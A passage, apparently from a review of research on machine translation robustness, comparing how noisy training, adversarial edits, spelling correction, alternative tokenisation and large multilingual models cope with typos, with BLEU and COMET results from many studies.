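| Key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Nat | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Rand + Key | 39.23 | 38.85 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Rand + Key + Nat | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

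Each model handles the kind of noise it was trained on, but little else. Training on keyboard typos raises the score on such typos from 8.26 to 38.88, but the score on natural errors stays at about 17. The exception is the model trained on fully scrambled words, which can also translate words with two letters swapped. The model trained on swaps scores only 2.72 on full scrambles.

Training on natural errors lowers the score on clean text by almost 14 points. This is probably because the program replaces a listed word every time it occurs, so the training text rarely if ever contains the correct spelling of about 40% of its words. That would also explain why the model translates misspelled French better than correct French.

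The 36.00 on natural errors is also less impressive than it looks, because the test does not show how the model would handle new misspellings. The training and test errors come from the same look-up table, which has 2.7 misspellings per French word on average, so the model had learned a list of known misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk report that about as many test words were missing from the training text as in the clean condition, so the misspelled test words were roughly as familiar to the model as ordinary words are.

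The model trained on three kinds of noise has the highest average of all the French models, 35.70 over six test sets, although it is not the best at any of the three. It also translates most of the scrambled text about Cambridge University correctly, but outputs "technology" instead of "order".

Belinkov and Bisk examined filter weights to see how one network can handle both scrambled letters, where order carries no information, and typos, where order is a useful clue. After training on scrambled words, the weights across each filter's six letters were nearly equal, so the filter did little more than add up the letters. Training on typos or natural errors gave much more varied weights, and training on a mixture of noise gave a level of variation in between. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that different filters specialise in different kinds of noise.

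They also built a model that ignores letter order by averaging the vectors of a word's letters, so it scored 34.26 on French whether or not each word's letters were scrambled. But this is 8 points below the charCNN model's score on clean text, and keyboard typos still reduced it to 4.27.

### Training on the most harmful edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their model while training it. For each batch of sentences, they used HotFlip's one-shot variant to make one edit in every word. They set the proportions of flips, insertions, deletions and swaps to match those in the lists of natural errors. Training took about three times as long as usual. They found that the model also needed clean sentences to keep a good score on clean text.

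These are their French results. The last two columns show results on test text with one edit in every word, chosen at random or by gradient.

| Training text | Clean | Nat | Key | Rand | Random edits | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Gradient edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
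| Rand + Key + Nat | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Gradient edits + Nat + Rand | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Adversarial training raised the score under the white-box attack from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.39 points. It was as effective against random edits as training on random edits, and slightly more effective against natural errors. The model still scored only 7.78 on fully scrambled words.

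The two low scores in the last column, 13.60 and 7.08, make ordinary noisy training look weaker than it is. For those models, Ebrahimi and colleagues added the noise each model was trained on to the test text before attacking it. For the models trained on clean text or gradient edits, and for the model in the last row, they attacked clean test text.

The last row shows a single model that they call an ensemble. Half of its adversarial examples came from the gradient attack and half from natural errors and full scrambles. It averages 32.30 over the six tests, compared with 27.40 for gradient edits alone, and it also has the best average in German and Czech.

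The test used the same attack as the training, with one edit per word. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not repeat their controlled and targeted attacks on the trained models. Those attacks can make several edits to one word, as in *Afuiguste*, so it is unknown how well the training protects against an attacker who wants to change a particular name.

### Random edits and human errors

Belinkov and Bisk concluded that synthetic noise does little to prepare a model for human errors. Karpukhin and colleagues later found that it can help a great deal. In their recipe, each word has a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of a character deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. The program draws new errors in every pass, so the model trains on different misspellings of the same sentence, with most words still spelled correctly.

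They tested their transformer, which has a charCNN at the front, on natural errors it had not seen in training. The table shows how many BLEU points the model gained or lost from the noisy training, with the share of misspelled words in brackets.

| Source | Clean text | Few errors | More errors | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −0.67 | +0.22 (2.44%) | +3.39 (9.72%) | +10.85 (39.36%) |
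| French | +0.33 | +1.15 (3.32%) | +3.59 (13.47%) | +7.95 (53.74%) |
| Czech | −0.39 | −0.12 (1.56%) | +0.60 (6.14%) | +2.27 (24.53%) |

Training on misspelled text raised the score on the most heavily misspelled German text from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. In Czech, it recovered about a fifth. Interpolating between the columns suggests that the training starts to help in both languages when about 2% of the words are misspelled, although differences this small could be due to chance.

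Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise did not include. To check this, they trained some German models on a single kind of edit and others on all kinds but one, then tested them at the highest error rate.

| Kind of edit | BLEU with this kind only | BLEU with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
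| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |
| Flip | 11.99 | 20.23 |

Deletions matter most. A model trained only on deletions, in 10% of its words, did better than one trained on the three other kinds of error, which together presumably affected 30%, so the kind of error matters more than the amount. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which forces the charCNN to recognise letter patterns in unexpected places. Leaving out a letter is also one of the most common human errors in the German list. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that single swaps, which Belinkov and Bisk did train on, were the rarest of the four edits in all three languages.

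The missing edits are probably not the whole explanation. The random edits used to train one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' models also included deletions and insertions, but in German that model regained only a fifth of the points lost to natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues regained half, though with a different network and their own test set. Their training method also leaves most words unaltered and keeps sampling new errors. Either feature could contribute, but neither study varied them separately.

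How much noise to add depends on the text the system will translate. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) describes models for ancient manuscripts, where letters are missing and scanning software confuses similar shapes. Models trained with noise levels of 0% or 10% lost about 20% of their score on damaged text. Those trained with levels of 50% or 100% lost 6% on average but did worse on clean manuscripts. The study suggests 50% as a compromise.

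Noisy training did not help overall on social media text. On a collection of Reddit posts, Karpukhin and colleagues' model went from 21.1 to 20.6 BLEU from English into French, and from 23.6 to 24.1 from French into English. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that only 2.18% of the English words in this collection are misspelled, so there was little to gain. Many of the unusual spellings are abbreviations, such as *catho* for *catholique* ("Catholic"), which no single random edit would produce.

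### Robustness in other languages

A multilingual model translates several languages with one set of parameters, so training it on French misspellings might also help it with German ones. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023) tested this with small subword transformers in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*. They misspelled 10% of the words in the French–English training pairs, left the other languages clean, and then translated misspelled text from every language into English.

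| Source | Clean text | Misspelled, before | Misspelled, after | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9 | 24.2 | 37.9 | 77% |
| German | 36.5 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 19% |
| Spanish | 42.2 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 24% |
| Italian | 39.2 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 25% |
| Arabic | 31.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 27% |

The "before" scores are for a model trained only on clean text, and the Arabic figures come from a separate pair of models. The shares in the last column are calculated from the other three columns. Some of the robustness carries over to the other languages, but they regain only about a third as much of their loss as French does.

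The transfer appears to take place in the encoder. When Pan and colleagues gave each source language its own encoder, the scores for misspelled German, Spanish and Italian moved by at most 0.3 points. This fits Issam and colleagues' finding that a model repairs grammatical errors mostly in its encoder. Transfer was much stronger when every translation direction had English as its source. Misspelling only the English–French training pairs raised the score for translating misspelled English into German from 16.6 to 22.2, recovering nearly half of the loss, because the shared encoder had learned to handle misspelled English.

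Pan and colleagues conclude that robustness to character edits transfers more easily between related languages, but their evidence is thin. They measure the gain as a percentage of the BLEU score, and the gains for Japanese and Chinese are small partly because character edits had lowered their scores by only 2.0 and 0.8 points. Arabic, which is unrelated to French, regained a larger share of its lost points than German did. All the errors in these tests were synthetic.

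### Correcting the text before translation

Retraining a large model is expensive, and users of a commercial service cannot retrain its model, but a separate spelling corrector works with any translation system. Peters and Martins compared two correctors for English. JamSpell is a conventional spell-checker that works on three words at a time and processes more than 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop. The other is mT5-Large, a multilingual language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which they trained further on pairs of misspelled and correct text. It uses much more context but is far slower, and it sometimes produces text with no basis in the input.

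They misspelled every word of a test set and compared the corrected text with the original using chrF.

| Error in every word | Uncorrected | JamSpell | mT5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Deletion | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Doubled letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Keyboard flip | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |

Deletions are the hardest errors to undo, especially for JamSpell. A word with swapped letters still contains all its letters, but a word with a missing letter may have several plausible originals.

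The large corrector raised the OPUS model's score on English-to-French translation by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words were misspelled. The gains for NLLB and Tower were smaller, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. A model that already handles most typos has little to gain from correction, and it no longer receives the original spelling if the corrector makes a mistake. The corrector also has about five times as many parameters as the OPUS model, so a developer who has enough computing power to run it could consider a larger translation model instead.

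Correcting clean, edited text did almost no harm. JamSpell never lowered a score by more than half a COMET point, and mT5 never by more than 0.11. On the English Reddit posts, however, both correctors lowered every system's score by at least one point.

| Treatment of the Reddit posts | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.51 | 79.20 | 80.65 | 81.33 |
| JamSpell | 76.42 | 78.09 | 79.17 | 79.68 |
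| mT5-Large | 76.41 | 77.88 | 79.34 | 80.16 |
| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.65 | 80.11 | 81.59 | 82.16 |
| Further training on similar posts | 79.37 | 80.85 | – | – |

Peters and Martins point out that both correctors, mT5 and JamSpell, were trained on other kinds of text. Few words in these posts are misspelled, so a corrector has far more opportunities to change a correct but informal word than to fix an error. With Tower as the translator, mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and worsened 34.5%. JamSpell, which makes fewer changes, improved 9.4% and worsened 23.8%.

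The fourth row of the table shows the gain from always choosing the best of the original and the two corrections. That choice requires a reference translation, which a real system would not have. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a practical version for a related task, in which language models simplify the source before translation. Rewriting every text did not consistently help, but choosing versions by their predicted translation quality worked better. A similar filter might prevent some harmful spelling corrections, although that study concerns style rather than typos.

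A corrector can still help a recent language model with languages it knows less well. Wali and Nisioi (2025), in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, built one for Hausa, which about 80 million people speak, mainly in West Africa. Writers often leave out spaces or type plain Latin letters instead of special Hausa ones. There was no large collection of corrected Hausa errors, so Wali and Nisioi generated over 400,000 sentence pairs. They adjusted the error rates until the misspellings differed from the correct words about as much as misspellings in real tweets do.

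The best small corrector tested, the 418-million-parameter version of the translation model M2M100, reduced the word error rate from 50% to 8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, prompted to do the same job, reduced it only to 27%. When GPT-5.1 translated the text, it scored 33.3 BLEU points on the original, 24.47 on the misspelled version and 27.26 after correction, so correction regained about a third of the loss. A native speaker judged 71.6% of a sample of 500 corrected texts to be right, so many texts would still contain errors when translated.

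### Errors missing from the training

A defence is most useful if it also works on errors its developer did not foresee. The next table compares results for French, calculated from the BLEU scores in this section and the earlier spell-checking test. Each percentage is the share of lost BLEU points that the defence regained on a kind of error absent from its training, though the spell-checker's training data is unknown.

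| Defence | Test errors | Loss regained |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scrambles and keyboard typos (Belinkov and Bisk) | natural | 5% |
| Google's spell-checker (Belinkov and Bisk) | natural | 18% |
| Training on gradient edits (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | natural | 24% |
| Training on four random edits (Karpukhin and colleagues) | natural | 28% |
| Training on gradient edits (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | keyboard typos | 75% |
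| Training on gradient edits (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | full scrambles | 9% |

The studies used different systems and error rates, so small differences between the rows mean little. The large differences reflect how closely the misspellings in training resemble those in the test. A keyboard typo is a kind of flip, so a model trained on flips to any letter handles it well. Training on single edits does not prepare a model for a full scramble, which can move every letter in a word. Human errors lie in between, because single edits account for 64% to 80% of the natural errors in the three lists that Ebrahimi and colleagues examined.

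Errors that produce another real word are harder for every defence. In one of Wali and Nisioi's Hausa examples, leaving out the space in *ba shi* gives *bashi* and changes "the food is not delicious" into "food bought on credit is delicious". A spell-checker that looks up single words would accept *bashi*, and none of the letter edits in the training recipes above removes a space. Wali and Nisioi included missing spaces in their training pairs, so their corrector could learn to restore this one, but only when the rest of the text shows which sentence the writer meant.

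## Changing how the text is split

If subword splitting makes typos more harmful, a model that splits text differently should be less affected by them. Researchers have tested this by keeping the subword vocabulary but varying the splits during training, and by letting the model read characters, bytes or an image of the sentence. Two designs from 2026 change how a tokeniser builds its vocabulary or how the model computes token vectors.

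### Several splits of the same word

A subword vocabulary usually allows many splits of the same word. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) gives the example of *Hello*, which can be split as *Hell|o*, *H|ello* or *He|llo*. To a translation model, these are different inputs with no token in common. A standard tokeniser always picks the same split, so the model never learns that the others mean the same thing. Subword regularisation instead picks a random split each time the model trains on a sentence.

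Standard BPE produces only one split, so Kudo used a different tokeniser. It gives each piece a probability and multiplies these to get the probability P of a whole split. In one of Kudo's settings, the program lists the 64 most probable splits of a sentence and picks split i with probability

P(xᵢ)^α / Σⱼ P(xⱼ)^α.

A small α makes unlikely splits more likely to be chosen. If three splits had probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the program would pick them 41%, 33% and 26% of the time with α at 0.1.

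*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) varies the splits with ordinary BPE. At each step of splitting a training word, it ignores each available merge with a set probability, usually 10%. It can split *unrelated*, which normally stays whole, as *un|rel|ated*, *un|relat|ed* or *u|n|relate|d*. When the trained model translates new text, BPE-Dropout uses every merge.

The four merges for *lower* from the earlier section show how dropout could help with typos. At a 10% dropout rate, *lower* stays whole 79% of the time, becomes *low|er* about 9% of the time and *low|e|r* about 8%. The misspelling *lowet* becomes *low|e|t*. Unlike a standard model, a model trained with dropout has already seen *low* followed by single letters where the correct translation was that of "lower".

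Dropout also makes token vectors reflect spelling more closely. In a standard English–French model, the nearest neighbours of the token *withdra* include *aimed* and *molecules*. In the model trained with dropout, they include *withd*, *withdraw* and *withdrawal*.

To test the models on typos, Provilkov and colleagues misspelled 10% of the source words by deleting, inserting or replacing one letter. They added no misspellings to the training text. The last column of the table shows how many fewer BLEU points the models lost with dropout.

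| Direction and training pairs | BPE, clean | BPE, misspelled | Dropout, clean | Dropout, misspelled | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 4.5 million | 27.41 | 24.45 | 28.01 | 26.03 | 33% |
| German–English, 4.5 million | 32.69 | 29.71 | 34.19 | 32.03 | 28% |
| English–French, 4 million | 33.38 | 30.30 | 33.85 | 32.13 | 44% |
| English–French, 16 million | 34.37 | 31.23 | 34.82 | 32.94 | 40% |

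This is fairly good evidence that unfamiliar splits cause part of the damage, because dropout changes only the splits, not the spelling. The reductions are also not far from the estimate, based on Heigold and colleagues' matched models, that reading subwords accounted for two-fifths to half of the loss. The remaining loss could come from the wrong letters or from splits that the training did not cover.

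Dropout barely slows translation, by about 3% in one test, but it can make training take much longer. On 4 million English–French sentence pairs, a model with dropout in both languages needed six times as many batches of text as the standard model.

### Choosing the splits by gradient

Kudo's method favours splits made of frequent pieces, but a typo often produces an improbable combination. Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, therefore train the model on splits that it is likely to find difficult. For a word with the usual split s and an alternative s′, they calculate

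score(s′) = g · (e(s′) − e(s)),

where e is the average of the pieces' vectors and g is the average of the gradients for the pieces in the usual split. This is HotFlip's score with whole splits in place of letters. Averaging makes it possible to compare splits with different numbers of tokens. It also discards the order of the pieces, so the estimate is rough. The program compares up to nine splits of a word and applies the highest-scoring one to a quarter or a third of the words.

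In one example, Park and colleagues misspelled two words in a French phrase about small windows (*fenêtres*) and a dehumanising scale (*taille*). The tokeniser split *fenêpres* into *f|en|ê|pre|s* and *taile* into *tail|e*. The standard model translated the phrase as "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve". The model trained with Kudo's method produced "Small fentress, a dehumanizing tail", apparently because the token *tail* is also an English word. Only the model trained on adversarial splits recovered the meaning of both words, producing "Small windows, a dehumanizing size".

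The next table gives BLEU scores for small transformers that translate French TED talks into English, with different shares of the words misspelled.

| Training | Clean | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split per word | 37.9 | 30.7 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| Random splits (Kudo) | 38.1 | 33.2 | 28.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 14.7 |
| Adversarial splits (Park) | 38.5 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 21.8 |

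With 10% of the words misspelled, random splits reduce the loss by about a third and adversarial ones by about half. With 50% misspelled, the reductions are only 12% and 37%. A model can use the correct words around a typo to interpret the damaged pieces, and heavily misspelled text has fewer correct words.

Training on misspellings can do more than adversarial splitting against the errors it covers, but it did not help overall on Reddit posts. For models without further training on such posts, Park and colleagues report four Reddit scores, and adversarial splitting raised all of them by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Learning to interpret unfamiliar combinations of pieces may help with rare words and slang as well as typos.

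### Reading characters or bytes

A character-level model receives *lower* as five units. Changing the *o* to a *p* changes only one of them, whereas the toy BPE tokeniser replaces the word's single token with four new ones. Deleting a character moves the later ones forward but keeps their order.

Byte-level models work in much the same way. A byte is one of 256 values that computers use to store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, *ê* takes two, and a letter in the Devanagari script used for Hindi takes three. A flip therefore changes at most a few bytes. Every character is made up of these 256 values, so none can be missing from the model's vocabulary.

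A small change in the input can still cause a large change inside the model. The first translation models that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked with HotFlip were character-level. Altıntaş and colleagues' byte-level model did slightly worse than average on English typos. A white-box attacker can also compute a gradient for every letter in a character model, so a model that resists random typos better may not be better at resisting edits chosen by HotFlip.

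Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021), in *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, found that character-level systems tolerate noise in the source text. But even with recent designs, these systems struggled to match the translation quality of subword systems. They were also no better than subword systems at translating text from unfamiliar fields or handling new word forms, even though Lee and colleagues count modelling rare forms of a word among the well-known benefits of reading characters.

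Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of general text before it learns to translate, may help byte-level models compare better with subword models. Edman, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?*, compared two pretrained models, ByT5, which reads bytes, and mT5, which reads subwords. They found byte-level modelling effective for translation, particularly when there was little translation data for the final stage of training. ByT5 was better at translating rare words and words spelled similarly in both languages. These findings don't directly concern typos, although misspelled words are also rare.

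### Comments and posts

Character models did worse than expected on real social media text. In *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021) trained four French–English models on the same 9.2 million pairs of film and television subtitles. They then used BLEU to score the models' translations of comments from Facebook, Twitter and a health forum, Reddit posts, and edited text.

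| Model | Source units | Comments | Reddit | News | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | BPE | 27.5 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 31.4 |
| Recurrent network | BPE | 26.1 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| char2char | characters | 23.8 | 25.7 | 17.8 | 26.3 |
| charCNN | words built from characters | 18.6 | 20.2 | 14.6 | 23.9 |

Both BPE models beat both character models on every test. The transformer's lead over char2char is smaller on comments and Reddit posts than on news and subtitles, so reading characters may help somewhat with informal text. But the transformer is a newer design, and the recurrent BPE model's lead over char2char does not shrink in the same way.

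Rosales Núñez and colleagues examined the 100 best and 100 worst translations by the transformer and by char2char. Char2char had particular trouble with names and words in capitals. It turned the game title *flappy bird* into "flappe bird" and the username *Cllaude468* into "Claudea64666". The reference translations of the comments contain 345 hashtags, but char2char produced only eight hash signs and the transformer 105. Char2char did seem to handle missing accents and letters repeated for emphasis slightly better.

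Characters missing from char2char's vocabulary, such as emoji, explain much of its weakness. On comments without such characters, it scored almost as well as the transformer. To isolate the problem, Rosales Núñez and colleagues trained char2char to copy random strings of 5 to 15 characters. It scored 92.9 BLEU on strings of known characters, but only 54.5 on a test that included unknown ones. They suggest that an unknown character distorts the model's representation of the whole input.

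Surprisingly, char2char did better with a smaller vocabulary. The standard model has symbols for the 300 most frequent characters and replaces all others with a single unknown symbol. Reducing the vocabulary to 75 characters raised its score on a second set of Reddit posts from 20.9 to 24.0, close to the transformer's 25.0. The unknown symbol then occurs more often in training, so the model presumably learns to handle it. The poor results on social media therefore reflect rare characters more than typos, and a byte-level model would not have this problem.

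### The cost of shorter units

Shorter units make the input sequence longer. Altıntaş and colleagues found that ByT5's tokeniser produces about three and a half times as many tokens per English word as GPT-4o's. Full attention therefore compares about 13 times as many pairs of positions. Designs such as char2char reduce the computation by shortening the sequence early in the network.

Even a moderate change in unit size affects speed. Provilkov and colleagues found that a BPE model with a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens took 44% longer to translate a test set than one with 32,000, because it split the text into more pieces. Edman and colleagues recommend byte-level models when translation quality matters more than speed. For a developer who mainly wants protection against typos, dropout is faster once the model is in use, because the sequences stay the same length.

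### Reading a picture of the text

*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021) describes models that translate from an image of the source sentence, without a tokeniser or a fixed source vocabulary. Across seven language pairs, these models matched or came close to the quality of ordinary text models, and they were more robust to many kinds of noise, including rearranged letters and characters replaced with similar-looking ones.

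Visual models have an advantage with lookalikes because these characters look almost the same in a picture as the ones they replace. Invisible characters should also disappear when a program draws the text. A visual model translates directly from the picture, whereas Boucher and colleagues' defence includes a text-recognition step that can introduce errors. A typo such as *lpwer* remains visible, so the model still has to work out the intended word.

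### A tokeniser that respects word structure

Rathore, Gole and colleagues (2026), in *SuTRA*, changed how BPE builds its vocabulary for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. Their tokeniser never separates a dependent vowel sign from its consonant. It also discourages merges across the boundary between a root and its prefix or suffix. Standard BPE picks the most frequent pair, but SuTRA ranks a pair of symbols a and b by

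S(a, b) = f(a, b) · Ψ(a, b)^γ,

where f is the pair's frequency and Ψ is the share of its occurrences that do not cross such a boundary. The exponent γ falls from 4 to 0 as the vocabulary grows. Suppose one pair occurs 1,000 times, always inside a root, and another occurs 1,200 times but crosses a boundary in a fifth of them. At the start, the second pair's score is only 491, so the first wins. By the end, frequency alone decides, and the second would win.

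Rathore and colleagues altered 10,000 words in each language by editing letters and changing suffixes, then compared the tokens before and after. They measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens found in both versions divided by the number found in either. For Hindi, the overlap was 0.386 with BPE and 0.875 with SuTRA.

Short words cannot score much higher than the low BPE figure. If a flip replaces just one token with another, a word of two different tokens scores 0.33 and a word of three scores 0.5. A word would need 15 tokens to score 0.875 this way, or seven if an insertion added one token and left the others unchanged. SuTRA splits Hindi words into about 1.4 tokens per meaningful part, so few words should be that long. The 0.875 average is hard to explain unless many of the altered words kept all their tokens, as can happen when two whole tokens swap places.

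On unaltered text, SuTRA beat BPE by 5.3 points on a version of chrF when translating from Hindi into Marathi, and by 2.3 points in the other direction. Rathore and colleagues did not translate the altered words, so it is unknown whether the more stable tokens lead to more stable translations.

### Similar vectors for similar spellings

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, keeps the BPE tokens but replaces the table of vectors that training normally fills in. A fixed formula converts each token into a long list of numbers with one entry for every combination of byte and position. For a token with the bytes b₁ to b_L,

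κ = (1/√L) Σₚ c(bₚ) ⊗ pos(p),

where c(bₚ) marks which of the 256 bytes occurs, pos(p) marks its position, and ⊗ combines the two into a single entry. A learned layer then shortens the list to the size that the model needs.

Two tokens have similar lists if they have the same bytes in the same positions. *Separate* and *seperate* share seven of eight letters, so their similarity is 7/8, or 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1. Insertions and deletions can lower the similarity more because they shift the later letters. *Color* and *colour* still have a similarity of 0.73 because the extra letter comes near the end, but doubling the first letter of *color* to make *ccolor* gives a similarity to the original of only 0.18.

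These figures treat each spelling as a single token, but a BPE tokeniser often splits a misspelled word, and similar vectors cannot fully make up for a bad split. In the toy example, *lpwer* becomes *l|p|w|er*, and position numbering restarts at one in each piece. The *e* and *r* are then in positions one and two instead of four and five, so the list for *er* has nothing in common with the list for *lower*.

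Shravan tested the idea on two language models with GPT-2's design and about 124 million parameters, one with ordinary vectors and one with the new kind. The test used 110 pairs of English prompts that differed only by one letter flip or swap. The model with the new vectors predicted the same next token for both prompts in 55.5% of pairs, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary model. The difference is only nine pairs, and each model was trained once, so it could easily be due to chance. The test also left out insertions and deletions, which these vectors should handle worst.

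A prediction counts as a success in this test if it is stable, but it can be stable without being good. After "Practice makes", the ordinary model predicted "perfect" but switched to "a" when the prompt contained a typo, while the model with the new vectors predicted "it" both times. Predicting the next word of an English prompt also differs from translation, where the model has to recover the meaning of every word in the source.

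## How far large multilingual and language models resist typos

Most of the defences in the last two sections target small models trained from scratch on one language pair. Much translation now relies on large multilingual models or general language models. Peters and Martins found these far more robust to typos, although none of the open models they tested uses a technique designed to make it so.

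### The same typos in four systems

They compared the small OPUS transformers, the multilingual model NLLB, and the language models Tower and GPT-3.5. The test sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. In each test they added one kind of typo (a swap, a deletion, a doubled letter or a flip to a neighbouring key) to between 10% and 100% of the words. They translated in both directions between English and German, French, Korean and Portuguese, and based the neighbouring-key typos on the usual keyboard layout for each source language.

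The systems score similarly on clean text. OPUS is within three COMET points of the best system in every direction except English into German, where it is 3.9 points behind. A much larger gap on misspelled text must therefore come mainly from the typos.

To describe each system's decline with one number, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line. If p is the share of misspelled words and Δ(p) the change from the clean COMET score, then

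Δ(p) ≈ β · p.

The line has no constant term because the change is zero when p is zero. Its slope β, called the COMET-slope, estimates how many points a system would lose if every word were misspelled, so a slope closer to zero means a more robust system. The table shows the slopes for English into French.

| System | Clean score | Swap | Deletion | Doubled letter | Keyboard flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
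| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

Multiplying a slope by 0.1 gives the estimated loss in score when one word in ten is misspelled. For swaps, the estimated loss is 7.1 points for OPUS, 2.2 for NLLB, 1.9 for Tower and 0.4 for GPT-3.5.

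The straight line fits OPUS poorly when nearly every word is misspelled. Subtracting 71.02 from its clean score leaves about 17 points, but in the test by Zouhar and colleagues described in the first section, even a file of empty lines scored at least 34. OPUS's score presumably falls steeply at first and then levels off, in which case misspelling the first tenth of the words lowers it by more than 7.1 points. The other systems stay well above 34, so their slopes are easier to interpret.

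GPT-3.5 has the best slope in 31 of the 32 combinations of typo and direction. The exception is doubled letters in Korean, where NLLB does slightly better. GPT-3.5 is generally weaker on Korean. Its slope for swaps is −20.89 from Korean into English, compared with −4.36 from German, so its robustness depends heavily on the source language.

### Size and number of languages

All four systems read subword tokens, so a model does not have to read characters to cope with most typos. The obvious differences between OPUS and the others are that it is at least 14 times smaller than those whose size is known and that each OPUS model translates only one pair of languages.

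Neither difference is enough to explain the results. Peters and Martins repeated the English–French swap test with three more multilingual models. M2M100, with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters declined about as slowly as the 3.3-billion version. Something else about NLLB must matter, perhaps its training text or its vocabulary, but Peters and Martins do not identify it.

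Within a family, larger models may still resist typos better. The smallest NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, was more robust than M2M100 but less robust than the larger NLLB models. But its developers trained it to imitate a model with 54 billion parameters, so it differs from the others in more than size. Across families, size does not reliably predict robustness. Tower has twice as many parameters as NLLB, yet keyboard flips reduce its translation quality more in seven of the eight language directions.

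### Posts from social media

Peters and Martins also translated Reddit posts. From French into English, OPUS scored 80.07 COMET points, NLLB 80.70, Tower 82.80 and GPT-3.5 84.72. These scores are weak evidence of resistance to typos, because few words in the posts are misspelled. After further training on similar posts, OPUS scored 81.67, higher than the unmodified NLLB, which suggests that exposure to informal writing accounts for some of the differences.

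A second collection, MultiLexNorm, allows a better test. It pairs social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions corrected by hand. Peters and Martins translated both versions and calculated ΔQE, the estimated loss of quality defined in the section on wrong meanings.

| Direction | Noisy words | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 6.9% | 6.54 | 2.73 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
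| German–English | 8.9% | 4.04 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| English–Spanish | 6.9% | 4.51 | 2.16 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Spanish–English | 7.7% | 2.80 | 2.39 | 1.98 | 0.91 |

The systems rank in the same order in every direction, so the advantage of the large models extends beyond artificial typos. The advantage is smaller on these posts, where OPUS loses three to six times as much as GPT-3.5, compared with 15 to 19 times as much when the errors are swaps in English or German. This is probably because the corrections also cover abbreviations and slang, which are not single-letter errors.

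Whether NLLB or Tower ranks higher depends on the measure. From German into English, NLLB's translations of the two versions share more wording (a faux-BLEU of 75.8 against Tower's 74.6), but Tower's are closer in meaning according to faux-COMET (89.85 against 87.54). Peters and Martins suggest that NLLB preserves the words, while Tower preserves something deeper.

### Realistic typos in 18 open models

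Zhao and colleagues reach a less encouraging conclusion about open language models. They tested 18 Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on tasks including translation, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They generated the typos with MulTypo, their keyboard-based program described earlier.

MulTypo picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. It never changes the first letter, because people rarely mistype it, and favours positions near the end. It also skips numbers, whether written as digits or words. This keeps the arithmetic problems solvable, but the translation test therefore leaves out errors that change a price or a date.

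For translation, Zhao and colleagues used 500 FLORES sentences in each direction. The instruction-tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 35.35 when the number of typos was 10% of the number of words, 31.39 at 40% and 29.68 at 70%. Zhao and colleagues do not name the metric, so these losses are not comparable with COMET points. The score may fall more slowly between 40% and 70% partly because MulTypo can put several typos into one word, so a 70% rate damages fewer than 70% of the words.

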